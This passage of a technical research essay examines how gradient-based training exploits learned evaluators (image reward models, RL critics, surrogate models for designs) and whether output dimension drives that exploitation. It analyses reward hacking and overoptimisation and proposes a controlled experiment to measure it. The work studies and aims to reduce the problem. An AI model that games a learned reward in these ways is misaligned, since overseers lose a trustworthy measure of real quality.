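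Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, may help when actions have many dimensions. Xue and colleagues needed it for stable training on their largest humanoids but not on robots with fewer action dimensions, and Otto and colleagues found that it helped SAC on the dog. It may limit how extreme a critic's score can become for an unfamiliar action, which would fit the extrapolation account, but neither result tests that mechanism.

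### Planning over action sequences

Some control methods optimise a whole sequence of actions at once. They train a model of the world, a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A planner starts from the robot's current state, feeds a sequence of actions through the model one step at a time, and adds up the predicted rewards. Because the model is differentiable, the planner can compute how changing each number in the sequence would affect the total, and adjust all of them to increase it. The model and its predicted rewards act as the evaluator.

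In planning, the output dimension is the number of time steps in the plan, called the horizon, times the size of one action. A 30-step plan has 180 numbers for the cheetah and 510 for a humanoid with 17 torques. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, raising the cheetah's score by one standard deviation takes a change of about 0.05 in each torque of the plan, or 2.7% of its range, compared with 15% for a single action. Exploitation by small changes is therefore more plausible in planning.

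A planner also adjusts the numbers of one plan directly, rather than parameters shared between states, so it can change each number independently and exploit an error that exists only in the current state. In planning, a gradient gains more over random search than it does for a single action. The best of 1,000 random changes averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the best change of the same size to 180 numbers is about 10.7 standard deviations above it.

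The long chain of predictions can weaken the premise that many small contributions add up. In a 30-step plan, the first action's effect on the last reward passes through the model 29 more times. That effect would shrink to about a twentieth if each pass reduced a small difference by 10%, and grow 16-fold if each pass amplified it by 10%. With growth, the gradient may be concentrated in a few early actions. DRaFT-50, the image method that followed the gradient through all 50 denoising steps, had a similar problem with growing gradients.

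Many controllers carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the robot's new state and plan again. The robot then never carries out the plan's later actions, including any that depend on a flaw in the model, but the flaw can still make the planner choose a bad first action.

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, remark that plans optimised through a learned model often look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories. They do not measure how this problem changes with the planning horizon. The remark is part of the case for their own approach, which trains a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories and generates plans from it, so that the plans stay close to movements in the data.

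## Can images and control be compared fairly?

Training on reward gradients made image generators garish and repetitive, and it made critics overestimate robots' returns. Neither result shows that output dimension determined how quickly the evaluators were exploited. A direct test would be to train a generator or policy through an evaluator at several output dimensions, keeping the task and the evaluator's quality the same. No published study appears to have done this.

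Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues came close to a fair comparison by varying image size, but they trained no generator. Kobayashi also came close by adding joints to his robots, but this changed the task as well as the action size. He suggests a link between action size and critic error that doesn't involve gradients. A policy that acts partly at random produces more varied returns, which are harder to predict, and he expects this difficulty to persist as the action space grows.

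### What differs besides the number of outputs

Engineers usually freeze a reward model but keep retraining a critic, which lets the critic correct its mistakes from new experience. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, with a frozen evaluator of text, the learned score almost always rises, while quality as people judge it tends to improve for a while and then often declines. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, so the critic has no new experience to correct it. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the same problem as optimising a design against a model fitted to old data, and researchers in both areas add penalties for straying from the data. If a small action space were protection enough, offline control would need such penalties less. Images therefore look more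 exploitable than control partly because their evaluators are usually frozen, whatever the dimension of the output.

The starting point also matters. An image generator usually starts from a pretrained model that already makes good pictures, so real quality has little room to improve. A policy often starts from random weights, and almost any change that keeps a hopper upright is a real gain. Exploitation should therefore appear earlier in image training at any output dimension. Janus-Pro fits this pattern, since training its two sizes on the same preference score improved realism only in the smaller one. But pretraining also helps image generators, because they begin with realistic pictures of the kind the reward model learned from, while an untrained policy starts with an untrained critic.

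Actions and pixel values both have hard limits, but the limits restrict control much sooner. In the linear calculation, the cheetah's six torques can raise the score by at most about 3.4 standard deviations from the middle of their range. The same calculation for a colour image gives about 1,200 standard deviations, far beyond any range in which an evaluator could stay linear. This difference is only partly a confound, because the linear argument already assumes a limit on each number, and that limit leaves less room in an action because an action has few numbers.

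Critics also learn from their own predictions, which makes control look worse. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an update that raises the score of one action also raises the training target through the score of the next action, which can make the scores diverge. Suppose an update raises the current action's score by Δ and the next action's score by cΔ, because the same network scores both. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap between target and score changes by (0.99c − 1)Δ. If c is 0.5, the gap shrinks by about half of Δ. If c is above 1.01, the gap grows with every update. A frozen reward model has no such feedback loop, and a critic would have one even if each action were a single number.

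Taking the lower of two critics' estimates further complicates the comparison because it causes underestimation that designers cannot control, according to *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2024). A modern control algorithm may show little overestimation because it deliberately lowers its scores, but its policy may still be following errors in the critic's slope.

The two fields measure quality differently. Control researchers can measure the return, while image researchers often rely on a second evaluator that can miss some exploitation. In control, a critic can overestimate badly while the policy still performs well, as the HalfCheetah results suggest. Overestimation counts as exploitation only if the return stalls or falls while the critic's score rises, so figures for overestimation alone overstate exploitation in control.

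A frozen evaluator and a strong starting point make exploitation look faster in images, while an evaluator that learns from its own predictions makes it look faster in control. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so the comparison can't be corrected for them.

### Steps, queries and distance

Clark and colleagues' factor of more than 200 can't be converted into the simulator time steps used in control papers. Distance is a better candidate for a common scale, but the answer can depend on which distance is used.

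Researchers who study language models often measure optimization by the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) fits curves for true quality as a function of this divergence. As divergence grows, reinforcement learning improves and degrades quality more slowly than picking the best of n samples, so one method can look safer when the two are compared at equal divergence. They look much the same at equal learned score, because the relation between learned score and true score is similar for both.

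KL divergence also hides the effect of output dimension that the linear argument predicts. If the numbers in an output vary independently with variance 1 and training shifts them by a list δ, the KL divergence is half the squared L2 length of δ. With a gradient norm of 1, raising the score by 1 takes a shift of length 1, which is a divergence of 0.5 for both six torques and 786,432 pixel values. Shifting every number by 1% of a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.0003 for the torques and 39 for the pixels. If the linear argument is right, output dimension should therefore have an effect in a plot of exploitation against the change per number, but not in a plot against KL divergence.

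### Designs optimised against a learned score

Offline model-based optimisation avoids most of these confounds. The task is to find a better design, such as a protein or the body of a robot, using only a fixed collection of old designs and their measured scores. A program fits a neural network to the collection, freezes it as the evaluator, and then changes a design to raise the score the network predicts. In the plainest version, the program adjusts the design's numbers directly, so the reachable dimension equals the output dimension. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe how a program can exploit the network's inaccuracies in unfamiliar regions, which they call "objective hacking (reward hacking)".

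Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, built a set of eight such tasks. Four have continuous designs:

- the body of D'Kitty, a four-legged robot, described by 56 numbers for the size, orientation and location of its limbs
- the body of the Ant, described by 60 such numbers
- the chemical formula of a superconductor, with 86 numbers, where the score is the critical temperature
- the 5,126 weights of a policy network that controls the one-legged hopper

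A simulator calculates the true score for the three robot tasks. For superconductors, the true score comes from a random forest, a different kind of learned model, which the researchers fitted to more data than the optimiser sees. They scaled all scores so that 0 is the worst and 1 is the best in a larger collection, part of which they hid from the optimiser.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, by Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), compares two ways of optimising designs with a learned network. The simpler method starts from the 128 best designs in the training data and follows the network's gradient for 200 steps. The other uses a network trained not to overrate the designs this produces. Each training step alters a real design by following the network's current gradient for 50 steps, then lowers the altered design's score and raises the real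 one's. The strength of this correction is adjusted so that, for continuous designs, the altered designs score on average at most 0.5 standard deviations above the real ones. They also prove that, for an idealised very wide network and a strong enough correction, the average score the network gives the optimised designs does not exceed their average true score.

The table shows the true score of the median design out of 128, averaged over eight runs.

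| Task | Numbers in the design | Best training design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Kitty body | 56 | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Ant body | 60 | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Hopper controller | 5,126 | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |

Plain gradient ascent did worst on the largest design, the hopper controller, as one would expect from the linear argument. Among the smaller designs, results did not follow size. The superconductor design has more numbers than either robot body, but it was the only task where the median optimised design beat the best training design. The hopper also had the fewest training examples, 3,200 for 5,126 numbers, and its training data included the best design in the whole collection, which made its benchmark harder to reach. Judging each method by its best design instead of its median changes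 the order again. The best hopper controller found by gradient ascent averaged 1.035, just above the best in the data, although results varied widely between runs. The best Ant body reached only 0.293.

A protein task supports the same conclusion. The design is a sequence of 237 amino acids, and the program adjusts a log-probability for each of the 20 possible amino acids at each position, up to 4,740 numbers. This is close to the size of the hopper controller, but gradient ascent produced a median true score of 0.838, compared with 0.789 for the best training protein. The evidence is weak because the true score itself came from a learned model and nearly every method did about equally well. The program also has to turn the log-probabilities back into one amino acid per position, which would erase most tiny changes.

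Neither paper reports the scores that the networks gave to the final designs. We therefore don't know the gap between predicted and true scores, which is the most direct measure of exploitation, or how that gap relates to dimension. The true scores alone don't show the gap, since a design may score poorly because the network was badly wrong or because small mistakes in a design greatly lower its score in that task. In the D'Kitty task, slightly changing the angle of one leg can ruin an otherwise good robot.

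The step sizes in these experiments would make the gap especially informative. Both papers multiply the learning rate by √d, and Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues use 0.05√d for continuous designs, after rescaling every number to a standard deviation of 1. If the network's gradient has a norm of 1 spread evenly over the numbers, each step moves every number by about 0.05 at any design size, so the rule in effect limits movement per coordinate. In the linear approximation, the predicted score rises by 0.05√d per step, which is 0.37 for D'Kitty and 3.6 for the hopper controller. Publishing the predicted scores would show whether they rose about ten times as fast for the hopper.

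The researchers found that the true score could reach a good value during plain gradient ascent if the number of steps was well chosen, but it soon fell as the ascent continued. With the conservative model, the score stayed nearly stable. Averaging the scores of five networks also helped plain gradient ascent, raising the hopper's median from 0.092 to 0.243 and D'Kitty's from 0.509 to 0.748. Averaging made no real difference for superconductors, so its benefit doesn't follow design size any more closely than the damage does.

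A synthetic benchmark in Kuba, Abbeel and Levine (2024), *Cliqueformer*, comes closer to a sweep over dimension. Its four tasks are labelled 11, 31, 41 and 61, apparently after their number of variables. The conservative model's score fell from 0.66 on the smallest to 0.25 on the largest, but plain gradient ascent scored 0.00 on all four, so its scores show no trend. If the labels do count variables, the function to optimise also becomes more complicated as the dimension rises, and either change could explain the fall in the conservative model's score.

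### Data coverage as a rival explanation

Kuba, Uehara and colleagues explain the failures in large design spaces by poor data coverage. A larger space is harder for the data to cover, and outside the covered region the network's predictions are little better than guesses. The optimiser moves into that outside region and picks the designs whose predicted scores are too high. This explanation does not depend on small errors adding up.

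How much harder the problem gets with more variables depends on which variables interact. In an example from Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, the true score of a seven-variable design is the sum of three parts, which depend on variables 0 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 6. If each variable has ten possible settings, there are 10 million complete designs, and 100,000 random examples cover at most 1% of them. But each part has only 1,000 combinations, and each combination appears about 100 times in the same data. A network with a separate component for each part could learn all three well and assemble the best design without having seen it. They prove more generally that the possible loss depends on how well the data cover each group of interacting variables, not whole designs.

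On this account, adding numbers to an output does little harm if they contribute separately, but even a few can be dangerous if they interact strongly. This would fit both fields without √d playing a role. A humanoid's joints interact strongly, and distant parts of a picture may too, for example when a prompt asks for exactly eight turtles.

In *Cliqueformer*, Kuba, Abbeel and Levine trained two networks on the same data, one of which had to compute its score as a sum over small groups of learned features. That network fitted the data only slightly better than the unrestricted one, but optimising against it produced much better designs. Two evaluators with nearly the same prediction error can therefore differ greatly in how easily an optimiser exploits them.

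### A matched test

Research on language models can already measure exploitation exactly. A large "gold" reward model replaces human judges, smaller reward models learn from its preferences, and researchers track the gold score while training against the smaller models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this design to study how the damage from exploitation depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data. To study output dimension, a formula would work better than a gold network because researchers can use the same formula at every output size and know its gradient exactly.

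Let each output be a list of d independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Choose three perpendicular directions in this space at random, and let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the output's positions along them. The true score is

q(x) = −[(z₁ − 1)² + (z₂ − 1)² + (z₃ − 1)²] / 4.24

The divisor gives the scores of random outputs a variance of 1. Only three directions affect quality, and the best possible score is 0 at every d. Different random choices of these directions give a family of tasks that are equally hard to optimise at every size.

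For each d, the experimenter trains a network of the same design to predict q, adding training examples until its mean squared error on new outputs reaches 0.1. Without this adjustment, the networks for larger d would probably be less accurate, and the test would mostly measure how hard the score is to learn. Equal error also fixes the size of the error's gradient if the error is a weighted sum of the outputs. In that case, its mean square equals the squared L2 norm of the weights, so its gradient norm is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 at every d. A nonlinear error can be steeper for the same mean square, so the experimenter should also measure the error's gradient by subtracting the gradient of q from the network's gradient.

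The optimisation would start from random outputs with z₁, z₂ and z₃ all set to 1. The true score is at its maximum there and its gradient is zero, so the network's gradient is entirely error and any rise in the predicted score is exploitation. Each output would move only along k random perpendicular directions, with one adjustable number per direction, so k is the reachable dimension. Three useful sizes are 16, close to a humanoid's 17 torques; 256, the length of BigGAN's code; and 4,096, the size of Stable Diffusion's latent for an image 256 pixels wide. Using these sizes for both the output dimension d and k, with k no larger than d, gives six conditions.

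Three step rules then correspond to different meanings of "fast". The plain rule changes each adjustable number by η times its derivative. The sign rule changes each number by η in the favourable direction, as Adam does on its first step. The fixed-length rule follows the gradient but rescales the whole change to an L2 length of η. Six conditions and three rules make 18 cases, and training ten new evaluators for each case would show how much the results vary by chance.

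The next table gives the linear account's predictions. The first three result columns show the rise in predicted score per step, in units of η. The last column shows the total rise when the root-mean-square change per output number reaches 0.1.

| d | k | Plain rule | Sign rule | Fixed-length rule | Rise at a change of 0.1 per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
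| 256 | 16 | 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 256 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 0.0004 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.006 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.32 | 2.0 |

The last column follows the √k rule from the analysis of reachable dimension and doesn't depend on d. (The sign rule gives about 0.8 times these values because it doesn't move exactly along the gradient.) True quality should fall by less than 0.01 over such a small change, so almost all of the rise is a gap between predicted and true score. Speed, counted in steps, can depend on d. When k equals d, output dimension has no effect on speed under the plain and fixed-length rules, but under the sign rule the largest output is 16 times as fast as the smallest. When k stays at 16, larger outputs are slower under all three rules.

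The three conditions where k equals d provide the strongest test of the linear account, which predicts gaps of 0.13, 0.5 and 2.0 at a change of 0.1. If the gaps were about equal instead, small errors would not be adding up as the account requires, and it would be refuted. The measured gradient of the error would show why. If its norm had shrunk as d grew, training would have removed the sensitivity that random networks have. If the norm had stayed the same, the evaluators must curve too sharply for a linear approximation to hold over that distance.

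The reachable dimension would be a poor summary of the risk if the gap grew from 0.13 as d rose in the three conditions where k is 16. That growth would mean that the errors were concentrated in the directions that training can reach, or were steeper in larger networks despite equal prediction error. If the gap stayed near zero until outputs had moved more than a standard deviation per number and then jumped, extrapolation would be the better explanation, as it seems to be for robot actions.

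An experimenter can test the coverage account by replacing the three separate squares with a score in which six or twelve directions count only in combination. If the prediction error and the norm of its gradient stay the same, the linear account predicts no change for small movements. The coverage account predicts a larger gap once outputs move away from the training data, even if d and k stay the same.

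The experimenter can use the same set-up to reintroduce the confounds one at a time. Starting from random outputs instead of the best ones shows how much a poor starting point delays visible exploitation, and clipping each number to a fixed range imitates the limits on torques. The most informative addition is to retrain the evaluator every 50 steps, after adding the current outputs and their true scores to its training data. Under the linear account, the outputs move straight along the gradient of the error, so the new scores provide information about the slope that the evaluator got wrong, and the gap should shrink about equally at every size. If it shrank much faster at 16 numbers than at 4,096, retraining would protect against exploitation better for small actions than for large images. The difference between frozen and retrained evaluators would then be partly an effect of output dimension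 itself.
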